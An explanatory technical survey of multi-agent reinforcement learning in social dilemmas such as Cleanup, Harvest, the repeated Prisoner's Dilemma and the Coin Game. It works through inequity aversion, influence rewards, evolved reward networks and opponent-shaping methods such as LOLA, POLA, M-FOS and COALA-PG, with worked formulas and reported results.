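Cleanup is a public goods game. Waste builds up in a river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow in a separate orchard. Past a certain level, none grow. Each episode starts just past that level, so nobody can eat until someone cleans the river, which earns no reward.

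In Harvest, players share a stock of apples. The chance that an apple regrows on an empty square depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. At each step the chance is 5% with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. An apple therefore takes 20 steps on average to grow back with three others nearby, and 200 with only one.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is a single action. In Cleanup, an agent has to walk to the river, clean repeatedly and walk back, and by then its co-players may have eaten the apples its work produced. In Harvest, the loss from eating the last apples in an area is spread over hundreds of later steps. A learner has to connect its actions with much later rewards while its co-players are also changing their behaviour. Hughes and colleagues call such games intertemporal social dilemmas, because defecting is the better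 choice over any short period.

Variants of these games are still in use. Meulemans and colleagues use a two-player version of Cleanup for their learning-aware agents, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current frontier models in a five-agent game derived from it. None of the models fully resolved the dilemma. One agent reasoned that it could rely on the others to clean and concentrate on harvesting.

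### The penalty, term by term

In a group of N agents, an inequity-averse agent i trains on

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over its co-players j. The first term, rᵢ, is the extrinsic reward. The second is a penalty for having less than others, and the third is a penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare these penalties to envy and guilt, and the names are convenient. Only the guilt penalty is prosocial, since an agent that is ahead does better when a co-player earns more. The envy penalty makes a co-player's gain count against an agent that is behind.

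The agents compare smoothed reward traces (the e's) because their rewards arrive at different times. Without smoothing, whoever had just eaten an apple would look rich for one step. Each agent's trace is a running total in which old rewards fade:

eᵢ(now) = γλ × eᵢ(one step ago) + rᵢ(now),

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast the trace fades.

Suppose three agents have traces of 2, 5 and 0, and γλ is 0.9. The first agent now eats an apple, the second eats nothing and the third is cleaning the river. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which give:

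| | First agent | Second agent | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New trace | 2.8 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Envy penalty | −4.25 | 0 | −18.25 |
| Guilt penalty | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Training reward | −3.32 | −0.16 | −18.25 |

The first agent is 1.7 behind the second, so its envy penalty is 5/2 × 1.7 = 4.25. If it had fined the second agent instead of eating, it would have lost 1 point, but the second agent's trace would have dropped to −45.5. The first agent would then have had no envy penalty and a guilt penalty of 1.18, for a training reward of −2.18. So fining is better than eating for this agent, even without counting any effect on the second agent's later behaviour.

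Each guilt penalty is small, but the penalties recur at every step until the trace fades. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used a fading factor of 0.975 and a discount factor of 0.99 in the same games. With these values and β = 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of all its co-players incurs about 1.44 in discounted penalties for each extra apple, which is more than the reward for the apple itself.

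In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, so guilt removes the temptation if β is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is worth −5α, so envy only increases the fear of being exploited. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does for agents with a 45° SVO target.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with a standard policy-gradient algorithm and varied how many had a penalty. In Cleanup, groups in which all five had the guilt penalty collected far more apples than selfish groups, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. The envy penalty did not help. An agent with the guilt penalty can reduce it by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others, but fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it.

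In Harvest, giving all five agents the guilt penalty helped only a little. The envy penalty helped much more, even when only one agent had it, because that agent fined those who ate too fast. Cooperating in Harvest means holding back, which agents can learn from fines because the fines arrive as they overeat. However, the groups lost a large part of their harvest to fines.

Jaques and colleagues report a collective reward of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest for the inequity-averse agents. Selfish agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments got about 0 and 400, though with a different training method. The Harvest figures leave out any run in which an agent never learned to collect apples. Such runs score very well because the apples last longer with one fewer harvester. Leaving them out is reasonable, but the figures therefore don't measure how often training fails.

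Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning. A selfish agent has to discover the long-term damage from overeating or not cleaning, while an inequity-averse agent is penalised almost immediately. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This fits their explanation, although a delay would make almost any reward harder to learn from.

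The two penalties also differ in how many agents need to have them. A guilt penalty grows with the number of cooperators the agent is exploiting, so it has little effect when few others cooperate. It also offers no protection against a selfish outsider, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are easy to exploit. A single agent with the envy penalty can change a whole group's behavior, but it does so by making others worse off. In a small two-player test, such agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer co-player's apples, although they gained no apples themselves.

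### Later tests of inequity aversion

A later experiment did not reproduce the success in Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues retrained inequity-averse agents in 2026 with a newer algorithm and groups of seven, and the average collective reward in Commons Harvest was −1,935. That is equivalent to about 38 hits with the fining beam per episode, even if nobody ate an apple. The agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The group size, map and algorithm all differed from the 2018 experiments, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that cooperation based on envy and heavy fines is fragile.

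In Cleanup, traces cause a problem because they only reflect past rewards. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner may soon benefit from its own work. With a strong guilt penalty, the agents stopped eating altogether. Mohamed and colleagues got better results by adding an estimate of each agent's future reward to its trace, with all rewards estimated from the agent's own experience. Each of the five agents then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The group's total was about 12% below that of the most productive group, in which agents simply gained from others' rewards. In that group, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning.

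That loss seems small for such an even division. The agents in this experiment could see the whole map, though, and cooperation collapsed when they saw only a 15 × 15 window. Their estimates of future reward were then based on different parts of the map, so they reacted to differences in reward that did not exist.

An earlier proposal also looks forward but drops envy. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compare the returns that agents go on to collect, and combine them as

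(w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 1, this is Peysakhovich and Lerer's weighted average. A lower ρ reduces the value of unequal outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, an outcome of 5 and 0 is worth 1.25 to either player, while mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the co-player does. A co-player's gain never lowers the agent's shaped reward, so the agent has no motive to fine someone merely for being ahead. In Cleanup and Harvest, these agents earned more reward and shared it more equally than both selfish and inequity-averse agents.

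### Rewarding influence instead

Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for influencing what its co-players do, which doesn't require knowing or estimating the co-players' rewards. After each action, the agent computes a co-player's action probabilities for each action the agent could have taken, and averages them, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. The intrinsic reward is the difference between this average and the co-player's probabilities given the action the agent actually took. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

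For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to walk towards the orchard or stand still. A co-player follows with probability 0.9 if the agent walks and 0.3 if it stands still, which averages to 0.6. Walking then earns an influence reward of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23,

and standing still earns about 0.18. If the co-player ignored the agent, both would earn 0.

In the first version, the training program read these probabilities directly from the co-players' policies. In a later version, each agent learned to predict its co-players' actions from what it observed, so it didn't need access to their policies or rewards. Jaques and colleagues report that these agents exceeded the inequity-averse agents' 275 and 750 points. The researchers used the best settings from a search, with five training runs each, and compared their results with published figures, so the size of the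 advantage is uncertain.

The reward does not include anyone's welfare, but it can still lead to cooperation because giving others useful information is a good way to influence them. One successful agent in Cleanup moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, so co-players who could not see the orchard could tell from its movements whether apples had grown. Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent might also gain influence uncooperatively. An agent that drives others away with fines would be a clear example.

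They argue that this is less of a problem when agents influence each other only through messages. The listener can ignore a message and chooses its actions for extrinsic reward alone, so it should respond only to messages that help it. Agents that were influenced more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They note that this may depend on repeated play, where an agent that sends misleading messages loses its influence.

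### Evolving the reward

Hughes and colleagues chose α and β by trying different values. Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network that computes an intrinsic reward from all the agents' reward traces, and they set its weights with an evolutionary algorithm. They trained a population of 50 agents, drew five for each game, and repeatedly copied the more successful networks with small random changes.

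When each agent had its own reward network and the algorithm selected networks by that agent's extrinsic reward, randomly grouped agents did no better than selfish agents in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. The networks tended to evolve towards selfishness because an agent that exploits its group leaves more copies of its network. Cooperation evolved when the program grouped cooperative agents together, but this requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent is.

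The other solution was to give all five agents in a game the same reward network and select networks by the group's total reward. The policies still competed on individual reward. Even with random groups, these agents did about as well as those with hand-set inequity aversion. This method removes the need to choose the weights by hand. It doesn't explain how cooperation could arise among agents with separate owners, because a central program imposes the same reward network on every agent and selects it by the group's total.

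The evolved networks differed between the games in a way that a designer would have had trouble guessing in advance. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to value others' rewards, while Harvest seemed to need a more complex reward. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the traces with each agent's estimate of its future reward, but this generally worked less well and was less stable, probably because the estimates are poor early in training. Wei and colleagues avoid that problem by using the returns agents actually collected.

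### When equal rewards are the wrong target

An inequity-averse agent treats a difference in reward as a sign that someone is defecting. This is reasonable if the agents are identical, but different agents can behave equally well and earn different amounts. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The first number in each cell is the first prisoner's payoff.

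| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| First prisoner cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First prisoner defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The repeat offender is 5 years behind if both cooperate, but only 2 years behind if it defects while the first prisoner cooperates. Defecting saves it 1 year and also reduces its envy penalty by 3α, so the envy penalty makes defection more attractive.

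Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's trace so that its lowest value so far becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Equality now favours cooperation, because when the prisoners' payoffs are rescaled in the same way, mutual cooperation gives both 0.67, while a repeat offender that exploits the other gets 1 and its victim gets 0. They also let the designer give a stronger social penalty to agents with more impact on the environment. Agents share their rescaled traces only with those they can see, and pass on the last values they received for the others.

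They tested this in a version of Harvest with ten agents, where five got 1.5 points per apple and the other five got 0.5. A hit from the beam removed an agent from the game for 25 steps. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. Under a 45° SVO target, they selectively shot high-reward agents. With the changes, both types harvested more sustainably, and the low-reward agents no longer targeted the high-reward agents. The changes also helped when the agents' beams differed in width, and in Coins, a two-player game in which a player loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

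A weakness of the rescaling is that an agent's past range depends on its behaviour as well as its abilities. An agent that has spent the episode cleaning may have a very low maximum, so a single apple could make it look as well off as an agent that has eaten dozens. Demir and colleagues did not test Cleanup, where this would matter most.

Rescaling also cannot settle what counts as equal treatment, because that depends on whether the designer wants to equalise apples, rewards, or how close each agent comes to its own best outcome. If every agent in their Harvest game ate the same number of apples, the high-reward agents would earn three times as much, and this would count as fair under the rescaled traces. The same issue arose when Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of five agents in Cleanup. Under every method they tried, those two ate about as many apples as the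 others and so earned about twice as much.

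## Staying selfish but anticipating the co-player's next update: LOLA

Prosocial rewards and inequity aversion change what an agent is trying to get. Foerster and colleagues' Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) keeps the agent selfish and changes how it learns. A LOLA agent adjusts its policy to earn more after the co-player's next update, taking into account how its own policy affects that update.

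### The three terms of the update

As before, θ¹ and θ² are the parameters of the two policies, and V¹ and V² are the players' expected returns. The LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner about to take one gradient step,

Δθ² = η∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²),

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ² and η is the size of the step. The agent then tries to raise its return after that step. For small steps, this return is approximately

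V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹ + Δθ² · ∇₂V¹.

Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to θ¹ gives three terms:

- The naive term, ∇₁V¹, is the ordinary gradient of the agent's own return.
- The prediction term, (∇₁∇₂V¹)Δθ², corrects that gradient for the fact that the co-player will have moved. It treats the co-player's step as given.
- The shaping term, η(∇₁∇₂V²)∇₂V¹, is the new part. It multiplies the agent's effect on the co-player's step by the effect of the co-player's policy on the agent's return.

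Foerster and colleagues dropped the prediction term and left its effects to later work. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restored it. An agent that keeps the prediction term but drops the shaping term follows an older rule called LookAhead, under which it adapts to the co-player's next step without trying to influence it.

The shaping term contains V², so a LOLA agent, like a prosocial one, needs to know the co-player's rewards, even though the LOLA agent places no value on them. It also needs the co-player's parameters and a guess at the co-player's step size. In games too complex for exact calculation, the agent estimates the derivatives from batches of play, using both players' rewards and action probabilities. These estimates are correct on average but noisy.

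### Why LOLA fails in a single round

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the parameters are simply the two probabilities of cooperating, p and q. The co-player's gradient is −(1 + p), so an agent that assumes a step of size h expects q to change by −h(1 + p). Its payoff after that step is

1 − p + 4q − pq − h(1 + p)(4 − p),

and the gradient of this with respect to p is

−(1 + q) + h(2p − 3).

The extra part, h(2p − 3), is the sum of a prediction term, h(1 + p), and a shaping term, −h(4 − p). This sum is negative for every possible p, so a LOLA agent moves towards defection faster than a naive learner does. With p = q = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the gradient is −1.7 instead of −1.5. The original rule, which omits the prediction term, gives −1.85.

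Given its selfish goal, the agent is right to defect, because defecting slows the co-player's own move towards defection. The co-player will move that way in any case, but it moves faster the more the agent cooperates, since there is more to gain from exploiting a cooperator.

Reward sharing can work in a single round because a prosocial agent values the co-player's payoff directly. But a LOLA agent values the co-player's cooperation only for its effect on the agent's own payoff, and in a single round the agent cannot condition its cooperation on the co-player's action.

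### Reciprocity and extortion in the repeated game

Now suppose the two players play the game repeatedly. The agent cooperates with probability k if the co-player cooperated in the previous round, and always defects if the co-player defected. With k = 1, this is tit-for-tat. The co-player ignores the past and cooperates with probability q in every round.

Over many rounds, the agent cooperates a fraction kq of the time. Substituting kq for p in the payoff formulas gives the average payoffs per round:

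- agent: 1 − kq + 4q − kq²
- co-player: 1 − q + 4kq − kq²

The co-player's gradient is now −1 + 4k − 2kq. When the co-player rarely cooperates (q near 0), the gradient is positive if k is above 1/4, so the co-player learns to cooperate more, purely to raise its own payoff. If k is at least 0.5, it learns to always cooperate. The table shows where a naive co-player ends up for different values of k.

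| k | Final q | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 3.48 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The agent does best with k = 0.5, which earns it 4 while the co-player gets 1.5. This is extortion, because the agent takes 3 of the 3.5 points that the two gain over mutual defection. Tit-for-tat would have shared the gain equally, but a selfish agent has no reason to prefer it against a co-player that gives in this easily.

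Extortion works here because the co-player has no memory and cannot retaliate. If both players use k = 0.5, each reciprocates only half of the other's cooperative moves, so cooperation soon dies out and both get 1.

In the example, the shaping term discourages cooperation in a single round, where the agent's cooperation lowers the co-player's gradient. It favours cooperation in the repeated game, where raising k by one unit raises that gradient by 4 − 2q, which is at least 2. For an agent that never cooperates (k = 0) and a co-player with q = 0.5, the agent's naive gradient in k is −0.75, so a naive learner would never start to reciprocate. LOLA adds 2h for prediction and 12h for shaping, so the total is positive if h is above about 0.054. An agent that assumes a smaller step keeps defecting, because the change it expects in the co-player is too small to make up for what it loses by cooperating.

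*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar dependence on step size in the full repeated game. With an assumed step size of 0.03, every algorithm tested, including LOLA, ended in mutual defection.

### Results in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one agent defected, it received 0 and the cooperator received −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Both agents could therefore learn to reciprocate, unlike the co-player in the example above.

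Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while naive pairs averaged −1.98. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from play, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 and naive pairs again averaged −1.98.

The researchers also report how often the agents played tit-for-tat. LOLA scored 81% with exact gradients and 66% with estimated ones, but the naive learners also scored about 20%. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, their average return would have been about −1.8, higher than it was. The measure must therefore count some behaviour that did not lead to cooperation, so the returns are a better guide.

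Letcher and colleagues compared LOLA with LookAhead in the same game. LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, while LookAhead agents mostly defected. Predicting the co-player's next step is therefore not enough for cooperation in this game, and the agent must also account for its own influence on that step.

Foerster and colleagues then paired agents with different learning rules. Second-order LOLA assumes the co-player is also a LOLA agent. The table shows the average payoff per round for the agent named in each row.

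| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

A selfish owner would do better with LOLA than with naive learning against any of these co-players. This is an advantage over prosocial rewards, which such an owner may have no good reason to adopt. The owner would also gain nothing by switching to second-order LOLA, which lowers its payoff against a LOLA agent from −1.04 to −1.17.

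When a naive learner meets a LOLA agent, both earn more per round than players in a naive pair do, with the naive learner gaining 0.45 and the LOLA agent 0.71. That is much less lopsided than the extortion in the example, perhaps partly because LOLA looks only one update ahead, whereas agents that look many updates ahead are more inclined to extort.

These results don't show that LOLA is safe from exploitation. Foerster and colleagues tested it only against other learning algorithms, most of them simple, and not against an adversary that searches widely for ways to exploit it. They expect that a strategy that exploits LOLA exists unless LOLA is an equilibrium among learning rules.

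### The Coin Game

The Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich designed, is a harder test because cooperating takes more than one action. A red agent and a blue agent move around a 3 × 3 grid that contains one coin at a time, either red or blue. An agent takes the coin by stepping onto it and gets 1 point, whatever the colour. If the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. (The penalty varies between papers, and Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, set it at 3.)

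Taking every coin is the selfish choice, since the penalty falls on the other agent. If both agents do this, half the coins go to the agent of the wrong colour and each agent averages 0 points. If each leaves the other's coins alone, neither loses points. In general, if a share x of the coins goes to the agent of the matching colour, the two agents together earn 2x − 1 points per coin.

Foerster and colleagues trained neural-network policies with memory on this game. Naive agents took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents matched their own colour in about 80% of the coins they took, which gives 0.6 points per coin, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

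Those agents could read each other's parameters, which is unrealistic if they have different owners. In a variant without this access, each agent fitted a model to the other's observed actions by maximum likelihood and used the model's parameters in the LOLA update. It kept refitting the model to recent play because the co-player was still learning. With this opponent modelling, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%, or 0.2 points per coin, which removed most of the benefit of cooperation. The variant still requires knowing the co-player's rewards, because the shaping term depends on them.

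Even the 80% figure is doubtful. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found errors in the original program. For instance, when both agents reached a coin at the same time, the red agent always got it. They say these bugs make the original results irreproducible. In their corrected version, LOLA agents cooperated much less reliably. However, Zhao and colleagues also used a later form of LOLA, shorter games and a different network, so the bugs may not account for the whole difference.

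### When both agents assume the other is naive

A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents learn together. They can still cooperate, as they did in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in other games they can do worse than naive learners.

Letcher and colleagues illustrate this with two cyclists who face in opposite directions on a tandem. They pedal with forces x and y, and each tries to minimise its own loss:

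(x + y)² − 2x for one, and (x + y)² − 2y for the other.

Each agent has an incentive to make the two forces cancel out, but also to pedal forwards. Naive learners settle at x + y = 1, with an average loss of 0. At that point, a LOLA agent calculates that if it pushes harder, its co-player will ease off at the next update. Both agents calculate this, so both push harder, and with a step size of 0.1 they end up at x + y = 4/3 with an average loss of 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

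Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), keeps the naive and prediction terms and reduces the shaping term when it conflicts too strongly with them or when the agents are close to a fixed point, where the naive gradients are zero. With small enough steps, SOS provably converges to a stable fixed point if it starts near one. SOS agents reached an average loss of 0 on the tandem and did about as well as LOLA agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. However, each SOS agent still assumes that the other is naive.

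Willi and colleagues addressed LOLA's mistaken assumption about how its co-player learns. Second-order LOLA doesn't fix it, because two second-order agents each assume the other is first-order, and raising the order further does not always converge. Their method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), trains two neural networks to produce the agents' updates, so that each update is the correct gradient step given the other. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a large step size, COLA agents earned close to the highest possible total by playing roughly tit-for-tat.

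COLA agents also failed to settle at x + y = 1 in the tandem game, even though they don't make the mistaken assumption that researchers had suspected of causing the arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates don't generally preserve a game's stable fixed points. Two agents can therefore each try to make the other give way even when both have correct beliefs about how the other learns.

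Zhao and colleagues identified a different weakness in LOLA, its dependence on how a program represents a policy. Suppose the co-player's program stores the number 10q instead of q. Its behaviour is the same, but the gradient with respect to the stored number is a tenth as large, and changing that number by a given amount changes q by only a tenth as much. With the same step size, q therefore moves only a hundredth as far. In the repeated game above, h = 0.1 would have the effect of h = 0.001, and the agent would never start to reciprocate. This is a particular problem for opponent modelling, because many sets of network weights produce the same behaviour and the agent cannot tell from watching which set its co-player has.

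Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA's cooperation depended heavily on how policies were represented in a game equivalent to Foerster and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. LOLA agents whose policies were stored as five separate numbers always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Agents with neural networks did so only 41% of the time on average, and cooperated in the first round 15% of the time.

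Proximal LOLA (POLA) limits how much each update changes the agent's behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than how much it changes the parameters. It assumes that the co-player updates in the same way. In its ideal form, two policies that behave identically therefore still behave identically after an update. The practical version only approximates this, but with neural networks it raised the two cooperation rates from 41% to 99% and from 15% to 68%.

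POLA agents also came close to the maximum reward in the corrected Coin Game, and defected against a co-player that took every coin. Opponent modelling reduced their cooperation only slightly, much less than Foerster and colleagues had found with LOLA. But the agents still used each other's rewards and knew the rules of the game well enough to simulate it. In the experiments with neural networks that remembered the whole game, each full POLA update took 600 batches of 2,000 simulated games, whereas a LOLA update took two batches. Zhao and colleagues did little tuning in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and think fewer batches would probably be enough there.

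## Staying selfish but watching co-players learn: COALA-PG and its successors

A LOLA agent needs its co-player's rewards and at least a model of the co-player's policy, and it usually looks only one update ahead. Later methods avoid both restrictions. The agent plays against a co-player that is still learning, then starts again with a new one, and over many such rounds learns by trial and error how to steer such learners.

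### A game made of many games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, a learning-aware agent and a naive co-player play 20 games of 10 rounds each. The co-player updates its policy after every game. The learning-aware agent keeps its parameters fixed during the 20 games, but its memory covers all of them, so it can notice the co-player's behaviour changing and react. After the last game, it updates its parameters to increase its total reward over the 200 rounds.

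Researchers call the whole sequence a meta-episode, and the problem of doing well in it the meta-game. For the agent, the co-player's learning is part of the environment, like the regrowth of apples in Harvest. If cooperating in the third game makes the co-player more likely to cooperate in the fourth, the agent's total reward goes up. As long as the co-player's learning rule stays the same, the meta-game has only one decision-maker, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it. The agent doesn't have to differentiate the co-player's update or know the co-player's rewards.

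Chris Lu and others introduced this approach in 2022 as Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS). Their agent has two networks. One uses the previous game to set the policy for the next, and the other plays. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaced the two with a single network, Shaper, whose memory carries over from game to game. They distinguish history, what has happened so far in the current game, from context, what happened in earlier games. An agent needs history to reciprocate and context to notice how its co-player is learning. In one test, the co-player stopped learning after two games. Shaper switched to exploiting the co-player's now-fixed policy and averaged −0.8 per round, while a version without context averaged −1.25.

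Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies, which try random changes to a network's weights and move towards the changes that score well. Policy gradients did much worse in their harder games, such as IPD in the Matrix, where two agents walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When the agents meet, they play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each agent's mix of coins sets its probability of cooperating. M-FOS earned 15.49 per game with evolution strategies, but only 7.42 with policy gradients.

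### Giving an action credit for what the co-player learns

Meulemans and colleagues attribute part of the trouble with policy gradients to an error in how earlier methods credit actions. Their method, co-agent learning-aware policy gradients (COALA-PG), corrects this error.

The error concerns batches. A naive learner can't learn much from one noisy game, so it plays a batch of B games in parallel and averages what it learns from them. An action by the learning-aware agent therefore has two effects. It changes the rest of the game in which it happens, and it changes the co-player's next update, which affects all B games from then on. COALA-PG gives each action the credit

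(1/B) × reward in the rest of this game + average over all B games of the reward in later games.

COALA-PG makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the action's credit, and sums these changes over the batch. The agent's goal is to maximize its average total reward across the B games in the batch. Rewards from the rest of the current game are weighted by 1/B because it is one of B games, and the action cannot affect the others before the co-player updates. After the update, the action can affect all B games, so later rewards are averaged over the whole batch.

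Suppose B is 16 and cooperating lowers the agent's reward in the current game by 1.5 points. If the co-player learned from this game alone, cooperating would raise the agent's later rewards by 4 points. Because the co-player averages over 16 games, the rise is only about 0.25, but it occurs in all of them. The credit for cooperating is −1.5/16 + 0.25, or about 0.16, so the agent learns to cooperate.

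The policy-gradient version of M-FOS, which Meulemans and colleagues reconstructed from its public code, omits the factor of 1/B. The credit would then be −1.5 + 0.25 = −1.25, and the agent would learn to defect. Treating each of the 16 games as a separate problem creates the same imbalance, because the agent sees only the 0.25 in that one game. Larger batches make the imbalance worse. When Meulemans and colleagues measured the two parts of the gradient during training, the part from later games was negligible under both rules and substantial under COALA-PG.

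The correction applies only against naive learners. When two learning-aware agents meet, neither updates during the meta-episode, so the games in a batch are independent and the ordinary policy gradient is correct.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

An agent can earn more reward by steering a naive learner, but it isn't obvious why two agents that are both good at steering should cooperate with each other. Meulemans and colleagues studied this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using exact gradients and policies that depend only on the previous round. They explain cooperation in three steps.

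**Learning-aware agents extort naive learners.** Even agents that began by always defecting learned extortion. Their policies closely resembled a family of extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. With the payoffs of the running example, one of these strategies never cooperates after the co-player has defected. After the co-player has cooperated, the strategy cooperates with probability 9/13 if it also cooperated in that round and 7/13 if it defected. Over many rounds, the agent's gain over mutual defection is three times the co-player's, whatever the co-player does. A selfish co-player that learns to raise its own payoff therefore raises the agent's payoff three times as fast. The co-player does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.91 per round and the agent 3.73.

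**Two extortionate agents push each other towards cooperation.** If two agents with this policy meet, cooperation soon dies out, because neither cooperates after a defection, and both get 1. If one of them switched to always cooperating, it would get 1.91. Each agent's policy therefore rewards the other for cooperating more, which always defecting would not do. These payoffs show only that each agent has an incentive to cooperate more, not that both will end up cooperating. In the simulations, however, agents that had learned to extort naive learners did end up cooperating when they trained against each other.

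M-FOS provides separate evidence for this step. Its developers trained agents first against naive learners and then increasingly against each other. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, repeated this training in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each agent learning from its own reward. The agents averaged 2.99 per round, where mutual cooperation earns 3. Agents trained only against naive learners had one of the lowest self-play scores in the study. In both cases, the agents could observe each other's policies.

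**To work from any starting point, training needs both naive and learning-aware co-players.** Training against naive learners moves an agent from defection towards extortion, and training against other learning-aware agents moves it from extortion towards cooperation. Agents that started with a 1% chance of cooperating learned to cooperate when trained with a mixture, but remained in mutual defection when trained only with learning-aware agents. In a group of only learning-aware agents, no co-player learns during the meta-episode, so an agent cannot discover that its behaviour influences learning.

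Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium in a mixed pool, because an agent that always defects could gain by shaping the naive learners instead. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because an agent can deviate from it to make naive learners cooperate sooner. The resulting policies still cooperated fully with each other.

But agents trained only against naive learners do not always clash. In IPD in the Matrix, two Shaper agents playing each other earned about 16.5 each per game, while two naive learners earned 5.56 each. So training against a mixed pool may matter less in some games than in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma.

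### Why LOLA agents cooperate when they look only a little ahead

Two LOLA agents can cooperate without any naive learners in the group, which seems to contradict the account. Meulemans and colleagues argue that LOLA combines the same two pressures in a single update. A LOLA agent models its co-player as a naive learner taking a few gradient steps, which gives it an incentive to extort. But the modeled learner starts from the co-player's current policy and still behaves much like the co-player after one or two steps, so the agent is also responding to another LOLA agent that rewards cooperation.

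If this is right, looking further ahead should make cooperation less likely, because the imagined learner moves too far from the real co-player. As predicted, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but got low rewards when they looked 20 steps ahead. When the researchers froze one of the 20-step policies and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms. So the 20-step agents got low rewards because they tried to extort each other, not because they had simply learned to defect.

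Adding the ordinary gradient of the agent's own return, which responds to the co-player as it is now, improved the results. With 20 steps of look-ahead, this gradient made up 60% of the update. The experiment is good evidence for the account because restoring the missing pressure improved cooperation, as predicted.

### Agents that learn from play

Computing exact gradients requires access to every agent's policy. Meulemans and colleagues then trained neural networks that learned only from their own observations, actions and rewards. Four learning-aware agents faced a naive learner in 75% of meta-episodes and one another in the rest. They weren't told which kind of co-player they were facing, so they had to work it out from its behaviour.

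Agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners. When they faced only naive learners, they coaxed them into cooperating, then exploited them towards the end. Agents with the same architecture defected if they used the M-FOS rule or ignored the batch. COALA-PG agents also failed to cooperate when the naive learners were removed from the pool. When the pool still contained naive learners, one COALA-PG agent could get an M-FOS agent to cooperate. The two agents each earned about 0.85 per round, where mutual cooperation was worth 1 and mutual defection 0.

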